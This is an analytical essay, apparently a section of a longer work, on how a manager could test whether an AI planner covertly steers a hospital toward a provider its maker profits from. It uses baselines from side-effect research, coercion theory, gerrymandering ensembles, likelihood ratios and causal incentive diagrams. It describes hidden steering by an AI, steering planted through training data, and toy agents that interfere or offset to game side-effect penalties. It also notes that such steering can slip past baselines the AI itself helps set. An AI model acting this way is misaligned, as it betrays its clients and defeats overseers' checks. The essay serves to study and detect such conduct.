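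Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and came close to people on several measures, but its choices were still less varied on average. Asking it to reason step by step brought its entropy up to the human level, but its chance of repeating a goal then fell to 30 per cent, well below people's. Telling models to behave like the university students in the original experiment helped little. Even Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, didn't reproduce people's choices. Every model was further from its closest human than people were from one another.

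The experiment is a limited guide to hospital software. Its participants were students choosing potions, not consultants choosing providers, the models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison. Molinaro and colleagues say that their findings still need confirmation in applied settings, though they got similar results with a second game and with GPT-5.4 playing the original on-screen version. The manager can't tell from the study how far a model's guess at the consultants' 90 per cent would be from the truth, only that she can't assume it is close. One model also varied so little from run to run that asking it 200 times would not give her anything like 200 opinions.

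### What would have happened without the planner

Research on side effects has its own baseline problem. An AI system that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designers can't list everything it should leave alone. One solution is to penalise it for changing the world more than it needs to:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance of the current state from a baseline state)

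The number β sets how much the penalty matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of baseline state from the choice of distance, and compares three baselines in small simulated worlds.

**Starting state.** The baseline is the world as it was when the system began. In one simulation, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The system only has to reach a square on the other side of the room, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the person eats the dish, nothing can restore the starting state. Under two of the three distance measures, the system learned to take the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. (The third measure avoided it by accident, because the system could never get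 back to the starting state and so paid the maximum penalty whatever it did.)

**Inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system no longer has a reason to interfere. In a second simulation, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the system is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the system took the vase off, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to break, which is called offsetting. Versions that penalised only irreversible changes avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

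The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the world as it would be if the system had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. The system is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. No version of the penalty produced interference or offsetting with this baseline. But the baseline requires forecasting, because if the system has just put a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact and the damage appears only in a forecast. So Krakovna and colleagues compare two forecasts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the system doing nothing in both.

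In these toy worlds, which Krakovna and colleagues present as a proof of concept, three reasonable meanings of "if the system had not acted" can lead to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour.

At the hospital, the starting state is the old records system as it ran on the day of the request. The inaction baseline is what would have happened to that system if the planner had done nothing, including any breakdown next winter. Both can help the manager see what difference the planner made to the hospital, but they don't help her with the choice of A because the old system isn't in the passing set, which is also why removing the planner didn't help.

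A reviewer might sometimes approve a plan to keep the old system for another year, and then inaction would be in the passing set. But the baseline would put all its probability on that one plan, so every plan to build the new records system the client asked for would score an infinite number of bits and look suspicious.

The stepwise version is more useful when the board approves a project in stages. Suppose the board would approve a data store on either A or B, and the planner proposes A. In the second stage, only applications that run on A can connect to the store cheaply enough to pass. Measured from the start of that stage, proposing A scores zero because A was already certain. The whole departure comes from the first choice, which might have looked like a minor decision about storage. To find it, the manager has to forecast what each store would have led to, as with the vase on the belt.

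Krakovna and colleagues illustrate another problem with the inaction baseline using a car on a winding road. If the AI driver does nothing, the car crashes, so this baseline would not penalise the driver for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one that works for every task. Following the road is also what a competent driver does, so designers who repair the inaction baseline this way are again taking it from practice.

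### What the client would have chosen

The hospital commissioned the design for its own benefit, so the manager might compare the planner's proposal with the design the hospital would have chosen if it had understood all eight. To estimate that choice, she could hire an adviser with no stake in the outcome to explain every design to the board, including the cost of leaving each provider in ten years. She could then ask the board to choose.

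This baseline can reveal a failure that baselines taken from practice or other planners would miss. If consultants and AI systems all recommend A out of habit, a proposal to use A will look normal by either of those baselines, even if A suits this hospital badly. This baseline also works for plans that nobody else could have written, as long as someone can explain their consequences to the board.

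But a fully informed hospital would presumably pick one design, or be indifferent between a few. Suppose it would pick the C design because C is the easiest to leave. The baseline then gives A and B a probability of zero, so every proposal for either scores an infinite number of bits. A planner that rolled an eight-sided die would miss the hospital's choice seven times in eight and get the same infinite score each time, though nobody would say that the die had steered. Bits are the wrong unit here, and the manager would learn more by asking how much the difference is worth. If the hospital would pay £200,000 to have the C design instead of the A design, it loses £200,000 by getting A, whether the planner chose A to bring it revenue, copied a habit from its training text, or chose blindly.

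The baseline can also miss steering that does occur. If the informed hospital would have chosen the same A design that the planner proposed, the departure is zero, even if the planner would have proposed that design whatever the hospital needed. In that case the proposal matched the hospital's choice by luck, and it may not match the next client's.

Estimating the informed choice is difficult too. The board's members may disagree, so the hospital may have no single favourite. Nobody knows what leaving A will cost in ten years. The explanation can also influence the board. If only the planner understands the designs well enough to explain them, it will have helped set the baseline for judging its own conduct.

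### Expected conduct and owed conduct

Philosophers writing about coercion have dealt with similar conflicts between baselines since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject. On the usual view, threats can coerce people and offers can't, but the two can have the same wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The robber leaves somebody who refuses worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the company doesn't. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on a baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

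"Expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to demand. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. They usually agree. Pedestrians, for example, predict that nobody will shoot them and have a right not to be shot. Nozick showed how they can differ with the case of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day. It is a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him at all.

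The practice baseline is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that consultants recommend A 90 per cent of the time, largely because they receive undisclosed commissions on it, and that consultants who take no commissions recommend it 50 per cent of the time. The planner's choice of A scores 0.15 bits against the first rate, which is what the hospital could have predicted from a human adviser. It scores 1 bit against the second, which is what an adviser owed the hospital, and on that baseline a run of ten such choices has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The manager can measure both rates by watching consultants work, but whether the second group sets the standard is a moral judgement that she cannot settle by further observation.

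| Reference agent | Kind of baseline | Chance of A | Bits for one A proposal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants as they are | Predictive | 90% | 0.15 | Is A likelier than if the hospital had hired a person? |
| Consultants without commissions | Normative | 50% | 1.00 | Is A likelier than if the adviser had met a proper standard? |
| Other planners | Predictive | 40% | 1.32 | Is A likelier than if the hospital had used another AI? |
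| Nobody | Predictive | None | None | What changed because the hospital used a planner? |
| The informed hospital | Normative | 0% | Infinite | Did the hospital get what it would have wanted? |

A claim that the planner favoured A is about probabilities, so a predictive baseline suits it. A claim that the planner failed the hospital needs a normative baseline, and it can be true even if nothing was steered. People who allege steering often treat evidence for the second claim as proof of the first. For example, someone shows that the hospital would have been better off with C, then concludes that the planner must have been working for A. This establishes a loss but not its cause, since a careless planner could have caused the same loss without favouring A.

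When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the moral baseline applies and the owner's proposal is a threat. The rule can also select the predictive baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts a case in which a supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says the addict must now also do something unpleasant to get it. Nozick supposes that morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and compared with that the proposal is a threat.

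The rule would not work well for the manager, because it would let her pick whichever baseline suits the hospital after seeing the planner's choice, and the company that built the planner could claim the same right. Whether the planner made A more likely than other planners would have doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Consulting the recipient makes some sense for a threat, where the question is whether the proposal makes his situation worse. But critics have attacked the rule even in its original setting, and Kiener lists Daniel Lyons among those who object to giving the recipient's preferences so central a role.

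Michael Gorr went further than Nozick and argued that the recipient's preferences should set the baseline in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that people can want almost anything. Customers would like free electricity, and workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so by Gorr's standard an employer who threatens to fire idle workers is coercing them. The client baseline has a milder form of this fault. It is limited to plans that would pass, so the hospital can't demand a free records system, but every proposal except the hospital's favourite still counts as a departure. In Alan Wertheimer's more restrained account of coercion, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that it would violate his rights. By analogy, the hospital could claim a right to an adviser that discloses its own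 interests and considers the hospital's needs, without claiming a right to the best of the eight designs.

Predictive baselines have their own weakness. According to an ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick that the normal course of events is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before, but he is making a poorer offer, not a threat. Professional practice can also shift, and the planner may cause the shift. If hospitals follow its advice for five years, new consultants will learn from systems that run on A, and the rate at which people recommend A may rise from 90 to 97 per cent. The planner's choices would then look more ordinary because of its own influence. The manager can protect her baseline from this influence by measuring practice before the planner is widely used, but that baseline will become outdated, and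 some of the later rise may be due to real improvements in A.

David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers suggests how to treat a planner that has already narrowed the options. In his example, an employer offers work at starvation wages to a destitute person on an island, who would otherwise have nothing. But if the employer has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the worker could have had without that interference. Similarly, when a planner offers the board a menu of three A designs, its proposals need to be compared with the whole passing set, including the designs it left out.

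## How electoral maps are compared with a baseline of lawful maps

Researchers who study electoral maps compare the chosen map with other lawful maps the mapmakers could have chosen. A US state with several seats in the House of Representatives has one district for each seat, and in most states the legislature draws the district lines. Many maps would satisfy the law, and the controlling party's choice among them can decide who wins several seats even if nobody changes their vote. Mapmakers can "crack" the other party's supporters by spreading them over many districts so that they lose in each, or "pack" them into a few districts that they win by much larger margins than they need. In this example, the lawful maps are the passing set, and the end is to win seats for the mapmakers' party.

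A lopsided election result can come from where voters live rather than from a rigged map. In her dissent in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), Justice Elena Kagan gives the example of Massachusetts and Maryland, where Republicans receive about 35 per cent of the statewide vote. In Massachusetts they are spread across the state, so ordinary compact districts consistently elect no Republicans, but in Maryland they cluster in two corners, where ordinary districts can elect them. Showing that a map is a gerrymander, meaning one drawn to help a party, therefore requires a baseline that accounts for where people live.

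### Generating the alternatives

In 2016 North Carolina's Republican-controlled legislature had to redraw the state's congressional map because a court had struck down two districts as racial gerrymanders. The leaders of its redistricting committee told their mapmaker, Thomas Hofeller, to preserve the existing split of ten Republicans and three Democrats. He did, and that November Republicans won ten of the thirteen seats with 53 per cent of the vote. In *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina*, Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2018) used four steps to estimate how often a map drawn without regard to party would have given the same split.

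1. **Write down the criteria.** They took these from House Bill 92, which passed one chamber of the legislature in 2015 but never became law. Districts must be connected, compact and nearly equal in population, must split few counties, and must comply with the Voting Rights Act, the federal law against racial discrimination in voting. The bill forbids mapmakers to use party registration or past election results.
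2. **Generate maps.** A program starts with any map, picks two neighbouring precincts in different districts, and proposes to move one of them across the border. It accepts or refuses the move according to how well the new map would meet the criteria. After 120,000 accepted moves it saves the result and starts on the next map.
3. **Discard the failures.** They threw out any map with a district more than 1 per cent from equal population, a badly shaped district, a county split three ways, or too few Black voters in the two districts where the law protects their influence. Of more than 150,000 maps, 24,518 remained.
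4. **Count old votes in the new districts.** They added up the votes that people really cast in 2012 and 2016, precinct by precinct, to see how many seats each party would have won. This assumes that people vote for a party, whoever the candidate is.

The enacted map can then take its place among the simulated ones, which researchers call an ensemble.

The program doesn't treat all lawful maps as equally likely. Each map gets a penalty J, a weighted sum of its faults in population, shape, county splits and minority representation, and the program aims to draw it with

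probability proportional to e^(−J)

so a map with one more penalty point turns up about 2.7 times less often. Herschlag and colleagues found the weights by trial, raising each until enough of the maps met the criteria.

### Where the enacted map fell

| Democrats elected | Simulated maps, 2012 votes | Simulated maps, 2016 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 162 |
| 4 | 89 | 6,861 |
| 5 | 2,875 | 13,510 |
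| 6 | 9,455 | 3,881 |
| 7 | 9,690 | 103 |
| 8 | 2,288 | 0 |
| 9 | 121 | 0 |

With the 2016 votes, 162 of the 24,518 simulated maps (0.66 per cent) matched the enacted map's 10–3 result, and one was even better for Republicans. That is a departure of 7.2 bits. With the 2012 votes, the enacted map would have produced a 9–4 split, because one of its districts would have voted 51.6 per cent Democratic. Of the simulated maps, 89 (0.36 per cent) matched that split and none elected fewer than four Democrats.

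An expert for the voters who challenged the map produced a separate ensemble of 3,000 maps, using the committee's criteria, apart from partisan advantage, and the same mix of seven past elections that Hofeller had used. According to Kagan's dissent, every map in the ensemble would have elected at least one more Democrat than the enacted map, and 77 per cent would have elected three or four more. The share of maps electing as few Democrats as the enacted map was therefore zero, which, taken literally, scores infinitely many bits. If the maps were independent draws, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true share is below about 1 in 1,000, so the departure is at least about 10 bits.

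Se counts are a coarse measure, though. Ten retired judges, five from each party, drew a map under House Bill 92's rules as a public exercise. With the 2016 votes, it would have elected four Democrats, only one more than the legislature's map, yet 28 per cent of the simulated maps gave that result. The vote shares within districts separate the two maps much more clearly. If we rank each map's districts from most Republican to most Democratic, the tenth and eleventh average 54.6 and 57.5 per cent Democratic in the simulated maps. They are 55.9 and 59.7 per cent Democratic on the judges' map, but 43.9 and 66.6 per cent on the legislature's map. That larger gap comes from packing Democrats into the three most Democratic districts and cracking them elsewhere.

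Herschlag and colleagues also generated more than 2,300 slightly altered versions of each map, changing no district by more than 40 precincts. These changes made the enacted map much less lopsided, while the judges' map stayed about as typical as before. An advantage that disappears when the borders shift slightly probably came from placing them carefully.

### Which lawful maps should count for more

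Researchers sample from distributions in which some lawful maps are more likely than others, although giving every map the same chance may seem neutral. Nobody has a practical way to sample all lawful maps of a whole state with equal probability, and most maps sampled that way would have badly shaped districts, because a border can wind in vastly more ways than it can run straight.

DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*, introduced a method that changes whole districts at a time. It merges two neighbouring districts and draws a random spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the precincts in the merged area without forming a loop. It then cuts a link that leaves two pieces with nearly equal populations, which become the new districts. Compact areas have far more spanning trees than thin ones, so the method tends to produce compact districts without an explicit penalty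 for bad shapes.

A tiny example shows how strong this tendency is. Suppose that a state has sixteen precincts in a four-by-four square and needs two districts of eight. One map cuts the square in half with a straight line. Another consists of two interlocking combs, each with a spine of four precincts and two teeth of two. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) gives the long-run probability of a two-district map under recombination as proportional to

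(trees in district 1) × (trees in district 2) × (neighbouring pairs that the border separates)

Each half of the square has 56 spanning trees and the border separates 4 pairs, so the straight map gets 56 × 56 × 4 = 12,544. Each comb has one spanning tree and the border separates 10 pairs, so the comb map gets 10. Recombination therefore draws the straight map about 1,250 times as often as the comb map, while the two would be equally likely in a uniform draw.

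The preference for compact districts may not be neutral between parties, even if most people would be glad to see fewer comb-shaped districts. If one party's supporters live close together in cities, compact districts may pack them without anybody intending it. It is also hard to say exactly how strong the preference is in a real state. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* reports that, for more than two districts, recombination approximately follows the spanning-tree distribution, but no exact formula is known. Researchers can use related methods to sample from other distributions, but very different ones need much longer runs. The one-precinct-at-a-time method used in North Carolina is slower, but its distribution is explicit, so an opponent can object to a particular weight.

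The legislature's map would have failed the limit on district shape, and it split only 13 counties, fewer than any map in the main ensemble. A defender of the map could therefore have objected that the simulated maps were lawful in a different way and so made a poor comparison. Herschlag and colleagues reran the analysis with looser and tighter limits on shape, and then with no limit. They doubled the weight on county splits, which produced nearly 15,000 maps with a median of 16 split counties, and tried a measure of compactness unaffected by jagged borders. They also varied the other weights, using smaller samples. The distribution of seats barely changed in any of these tests.

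The choice of election data mattered more. The average simulated map elects 4.9 Democrats with the 2016 votes and 6.5 with the 2012 votes. The enacted map is at the Republican edge of the range in both cases. The 3,000-map ensemble also had a typical result about one seat more Democratic than the 2016 figures in the table. These shifts don't change the verdict because the enacted map was so extreme. If 30 per cent of the ensemble had matched the map, a shift of one seat could have changed the result from ordinary to suspicious, or the reverse.

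However, all these baselines leave party out. They don't include the maps that party-controlled legislatures usually draw. Including those maps would be the equivalent of asking what consultants normally recommend. Kagan described the North Carolina and Maryland gerrymanders as "typical of many", so the 10–3 map might look fairly ordinary beside other legislatures' maps.

### The argument in *Rucho*

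Lower federal courts struck down the North Carolina map and a Maryland map that Democrats had drawn to take a seat from Republicans. In June 2019 the Supreme Court threw out both rulings by five votes to four and ruled that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Chief Justice John Roberts, for the majority, accepted that partisanship had driven both maps, but he found no standard in the Constitution for judging when partisanship has gone too far. A judge would first have to define fairness, which Roberts considered a political choice. It might mean more competitive seats, a suitable number of safe seats for each party, or respect for traditional criteria such as compactness. The judge would then have to decide how large a departure from that definition to allow.

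Kagan replied that judges don't need a definition of fairness. Her baseline is the map the state would have drawn, given its geography and its own criteria, if its politicians had not been seeking partisan gain. The ensembles estimate that baseline. Under the test she defended, challengers must show that the mapmakers' main purpose was to entrench their party and that the map substantially weakened the other side's votes. The state can then keep its map if it gives a legitimate reason for it.

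Roberts objected that criteria vary between states and from year to year, and that the people accused of gerrymandering write them. He argued that the same map could be lawful or unlawful depending on the mapmakers' stated aims, which made the test "indeterminate and arbitrary". He also asked whether 20, 40 or 60 per cent away from the median map would be acceptable, and why. Kagan saw the variation as an advantage, because a baseline made from the state's own criteria keeps the judge's preferences out. She said that a map more lopsided than all of 3,000 alternatives was past any sensible cut-off.

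Kagan has the better argument about the baseline. An ensemble can show that a map favours Republicans without anybody deciding how many seats Republicans deserve. Roberts's worry about who writes the criteria also had little force in North Carolina, because the committee's criteria and House Bill 92's led to the same verdict. It would have more force against a legislature that expected the test and adopted neutral-sounding criteria because they moved the ensemble's median in its favour.

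Roberts is right, though, that a distribution doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. The 10–3 result turned up in 0.66 per cent of the Duke maps, and people have to decide how rare a result must be before a court rejects the map. Judges often decide such matters of degree, as Kagan pointed out, so the lack of a fixed cut-off seems a reason to intervene only in extreme cases, which is all she proposed.

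### Simulated maps in court since then

*Rucho* left state courts free to apply their own states' constitutions, and courts in Florida and Pennsylvania had already struck down maps on that basis. Comparison with simulated maps has also spread beyond the best-known disputes. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) compares New Hampshire's State Senate and Executive Council districts with millions of simulated ones, and treats a result in the extreme tail of the simulated distribution as evidence of the mapmakers' intentions. The lawsuit over those districts had not used simulated maps.

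In federal court, simulated maps now matter mainly in cases about race. The leading decision is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which six U.S. Supreme Court justices narrowed the Voting Rights Act's protection against maps that weaken minority votes. They held that minority voters are entitled to whatever chance of electing their candidates results from the state's permissible criteria. In his opinion, Justice Samuel Alito compared those criteria to the parameters of a mapmaking algorithm. If the algorithm yields many maps with districts where a minority group forms a majority, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting them all, a court can infer that race was the motive.

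The 2026 baseline resembles Kagan's method, except that the permissible criteria now include partisan advantage. Challengers must draw alternative maps without using race that achieve all the state's lawful goals as well as the enacted map does. Those goals can include a target number of seats for a party or a winning margin for an incumbent. The 2026 baseline depends on what mapmakers say they wanted, as did the baseline that the majority rejected in 2019 under a different law.

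A declared partisan aim can therefore protect a map in court. In 2025 California's voters approved a map meant to win Democrats five more seats, in response to a Republican map in Texas. Republicans sued, claiming that race had determined the lines. CBS News' *Court upholds Prop 50* (2026) reports that two of three federal judges rejected the claim in January 2026 because the evidence showed a political gerrymander. In February the Supreme Court let California use the map. KIOS's *The Supreme Court lets California use its new, Democratic-friendly congressional map* (2026) adds that the Trump administration had argued unsuccessfully that the challengers' alternative maps met the state's partisan goals.

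If the partisan aim of ten Republican seats counts as a criterion, every map in the baseline has ten, and North Carolina's 2016 map departs from the baseline by 0 bits instead of 7.2. For this reason, Herschlag and colleagues used House Bill 92 instead of the committee's official criteria.

### From maps to planners

The hospital's board can copy the practice of fixing criteria in advance. The North Carolina committee did not do this with its partisan criterion, which it approved only after Hofeller had used it. If the board writes down its requirements before it sees any design, including whether the choice of provider may count, nobody can adjust the baseline afterwards to suit the proposal. If the hospital decides that it wants provider A, choosing A would not depart from the baseline. But if the planner or its maker suggested that requirement, the score would be zero even though one of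 them had favoured A.

The manager can also check whether her verdict holds when the baseline changes, as the verdict on North Carolina did. Hers doesn't, because a run of ten A proposals is unlikely when she counts designs or providers, or draws from the rival planners' answers, but ordinary by the consultants' habits. She can still complain, but she has to argue that the consultants are the wrong comparison.

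The North Carolina researchers knew which outcome to count, because everyone knew beforehand that Republican legislators wanted Republican seats, and the committee's co-chair said so in public. The manager, by contrast, only suspects that the planner's aims include revenue for A. The planner might instead favour a programming language, a type of contract, or something she hasn't thought of. If she checks 100 unrelated features of the designs, each with a 1 in 100 chance of looking odd, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one oddity even if the planner chose blindly.

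Maps are also unusually easy for a program to generate and check. A map of North Carolina assigns about 2,700 precincts to thirteen districts, formulas test most of the criteria, and votes from past elections are used to calculate the result under each map. No simple program can write thousands of working records systems. The manager would need another AI planner to write them, and her ensemble would then reflect that planner's habits. The board would also have to review every design to determine whether it belonged in the passing set. At an hour each, reviewing 24,518 designs would take nearly twelve years of 40-hour weeks. An AI reviewer could finish much sooner, but the baseline would then consist of designs the AI would pass, which may differ from those the board would pass.

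## Testing whether a choice follows the planner's own ends

A baseline can show that the planner favours provider A, but whether this is steering depends on the reason. The manager can first ask how well an aim of the planner's own would explain the proposals she already has. If a harmless explanation fits them equally well, she can change what the planner stands to gain from A and see whether its proposals change.

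### What past choices can show

Yudkowsky's bits measure how unlikely a baseline is to serve the planner's supposed ends at least as well as the planner's choice did. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* warns that such an unlikely result isn't necessarily evidence of an aim. Suppose we know that any optimiser at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, and the outcome scores 10. Without an optimiser, an outcome at least that good had a 1 in 1,024 chance. But an optimiser would have done better, so the outcome is evidence that none was present.

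The reader compares this mistake to a fallacy about p-values. A p-value is a tail probability, which covers everything at least as extreme as what happened. The strength of the evidence depends only on what did happen:

likelihood ratio = probability of the choice if the planner has the aim ÷ probability of the choice if it doesn't

To calculate this ratio, we need a model of how a planner with an aim would choose. In one simple model, it draws N plans at random from the baseline and proposes the one that serves its ends best. If N is 1, it chooses blindly. If the proposed plan serves those ends better than a share x of all the plans, the choice is

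N × x^(N−1)

times as likely as it would be from a blind chooser. For a choice at the 99th percentile, x is 0.99.

| Plans the chooser picks from (N) | Likelihood compared with a blind choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

A blind chooser picks a plan at or above the 99th percentile only 1 time in 100. But taking the best of N plans makes a choice at exactly the 99th percentile at most about 37 times as likely as blind choice does, whatever the value of N. A chooser that took the best of 1,000 plans would usually land well above the 99th percentile, so this choice is evidence against that kind of chooser.

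At the hospital, five of the eight designs are equally good for A's revenue. A planner that aimed at that revenue would propose A almost every time, so one A proposal is at most 1.6 times as likely from such a planner as from a blind draw. Ten in a row are 110 times as likely. If the manager thought beforehand that 1 planner in 1,000 had this aim, ten in a row should raise her estimate to about 10 per cent. If she compares the aim with the consultants' habits instead of a blind draw, ten in a row are only 2.9 times as likely, and her estimate rises to about 0.3 per cent.

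These ratios compare an aim with a draw from a baseline. A planner that always proposed A out of habit would also produce the run of ten A proposals, and a thousand more would fit the habit and the aim equally well.

The evidence is also weaker if the manager works out the aim from the choice. Suppose the designs differ in twenty unrelated features, and the planner's choice is at the 99th percentile for one of them, such as contract length. If she had named that feature beforehand, a planner that took the best of ten plans would be 9.1 times as likely to make the choice as a blind one. If she had thought all twenty equally likely to be the aim, she has to average the ratios for all twenty. The other nineteen average about 1 if the choice is unremarkable in those respects, so the overall ratio is about 1.4. Yudkowsky describes this as using up some of the evidence to infer the ends, which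 leaves less to support the claim that there are any. The manager can avoid the problem by using one set of proposals to guess the aim and a fresh set to test it.

Many choices can provide strong evidence of a small bias. Suppose the planner chooses between equally good A and B designs for 1,000 hospitals and picks A 550 times. Fair coin tosses would average 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the result is 3.2 standard deviations above that average. A chooser that picks A 55 per cent of the time is about 150 times as likely as a fair coin to produce exactly that result. If the planner had picked A in 55 of 100 choices, the result would be only one standard deviation above average, and the biased chooser would be less than twice as likely as the coin to produce it. Even the longer record shows only that the planner leans towards A. If A's documentation is slightly clearer, the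 lean may have nothing to do with A's revenue.

### Changing what the planner stands to gain

To separate an aim from a habit, the manager can send the planner the hospital's brief many times. In half the copies, the company that built the planner owns provider A. In the other half, it has sold A to an unrelated buyer. The designs, prices and service terms are the same in every copy.

Suppose the planner proposes A 80 per cent of the time under the first owner and 50 per cent under the second. Then 30 percentage points of A's share depends on ownership. The manager can work this out without a probability distribution over the plans. The difference is 30 points whether she thinks there are eight designs or 26, and whether consultants recommend A rarely or nearly always.

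She needs enough trials. With 100 copies of each brief, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 17 to 43 points. With ten of each, it runs from about −10 to 70, so she could not rule out that the sale made no difference.

The change in wording could also affect the result. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' preferences change with how the options are presented, and argues that a model can reason well and still show no stable preference in its choices. The manager should therefore shuffle the order of the designs and include a third version of the brief with irrelevant news, such as one stranger selling provider C to another. If that news alone lowers A's share from 80 to 70 per cent, only 20 of the 30 points are clearly due to A's change of owner.

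She should also check that her test can detect an aim when there is one. She could give one copy of the planner a hidden instruction to favour the company's products and another copy an instruction to ignore them. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, use a similar check in a benchmark for AI agents with installed identities, which include an order of priority among values. They ask some questions twice in the same words, under identities that require opposite answers. An agent counts as sensitive to its identity only if its answer changes and is correct both times, because a default answer can be right by luck for one identity but not for both.

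### Luck and decisiveness

The political theorist Brian Barry made much the same division in a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. As Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote him, luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you do try. Together they make up success:

success = luck + decisiveness

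In the hospital example, the company gets its way 80 per cent of the time. It would have done so 50 per cent of the time with a planner that had no stake in A, so 50 of those percentage points are luck and 30 are decisiveness.

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) applies the equation to voting, where a voter is successful if she gets the result she voted for and decisive if that result also depended on her vote. The equation holds for any voting rule and any probability distribution over the votes. Suppose three people vote by simple majority, and every combination of votes is equally likely. Each voter succeeds three-quarters of the time and is decisive half the time, so she succeeds by luck a quarter of the time. If the three always agree, each succeeds every time but is never decisive.

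Scholars once treated success and decisiveness as nearly the same thing because, when all combinations of votes are equally likely, twice the success equals one plus the decisiveness, so one determines the other. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this equation holds for every voting rule only under that condition. Similarly, the manager can't work out from A's 80 per cent share how much depended on the planner's stake unless she assumes how the planner would have chosen without one. The experiment directly measures how often the planner chooses A without a stake.

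Barry distinguished power from both quantities. An actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome, whether or not he meets any. If A's designs are clearly the best for the hospital, the planner may propose A every time under either owner. The planner's stake then makes no difference, but the manager has learned nothing about what the planner would do if B were better. She should repeat the experiment with briefs that give the hospital progressively stronger reasons to choose B. Suppose that when B is somewhat better, the planner proposes A in 60 per cent of cases under the old owner and 10 per cent under the new one. The stake now accounts for a difference of 50 percentage points, and in many of those cases the hospital gets a worse design.

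"Luck" can be a misleading name for the remaining 50 points in the original test. Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to "systematic luck", which people have when society is arranged so that they get what they want without acting. His examples include capitalists, whose interests governments tend to protect because of electoral pressures. Lukes and Haglund object that a lasting match between someone's interests and outcomes can't plausibly be due to chance alone. Earlier political choices gave capitalists their position, and calling it luck hides those choices.

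The company could also have created this luck itself by filling the planner's training data with examples that use A. The planner might then propose A out of habit and continue to do so after a sale. Those proposals would count as luck in the experiment because they don't depend on the planner's current stake. That is correct about the planner, but it doesn't rule out that the company steered the choice through training.

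### Aims in causal diagrams

Researchers have given formal definitions of incentives that work in a similar way. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a diagram. Its nodes stand for chance events, a decision and the decision-maker's utility, and its arrows show what affects what. They define two kinds of incentive:

- A variable has a response incentive if every optimal way of deciding responds to it, so that some change in the variable would change the decision.
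- A decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can affect its own utility by influencing that variable. Formally, imagine that an alternative decision changes only that variable and whatever follows from it. There is an incentive if this would change expected utility, for every optimal way of deciding.

The first kind concerns what moves the choice. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects grades, but gender has no effect on grades. The most accurate predictor ignores gender and responds to race through the school, even though it isn't told the applicant's race. Similarly, the planner may still respond to ownership after the manager deletes the owner's name from the brief, if the contract terms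 reveal who the owner is.

A decision is unfair in one sense if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute. The test for steering has the same structure, with ownership as the attribute.

The second kind concerns what the choice is for. A system that recommends posts to maximise clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, since users with stronger emotions may click more predictably. If the system is instead rewarded for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions, changing the users' opinions doesn't increase its reward. An instrumental control incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility, and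 the second design has no such path through the users' changed opinions.

For the planner, the path would run from the proposal to the choice of provider, to the company's revenue, and then to the planner's reward. If the reward depended only on how well the design served the hospital, there would be no arrow from revenue to reward. The planner's proposals would still affect the company's revenue, but the reward would give it no reason to seek that revenue.

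These diagrams describe what the objective rewards, and a trained planner may do something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives, which concern what optimal policies would gain, from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. Both require the same kind of path. The manager could therefore rule out this aim if she knew that there was no path and that the planner pursued only the reward in the diagram. Finding a path would show that the aim was possible, but not that the planner had it. Everitt and colleagues also note that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires knowing the causal relationships first. The manager probably doesn't know what the company rewarded during training.

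### Systems that would adapt

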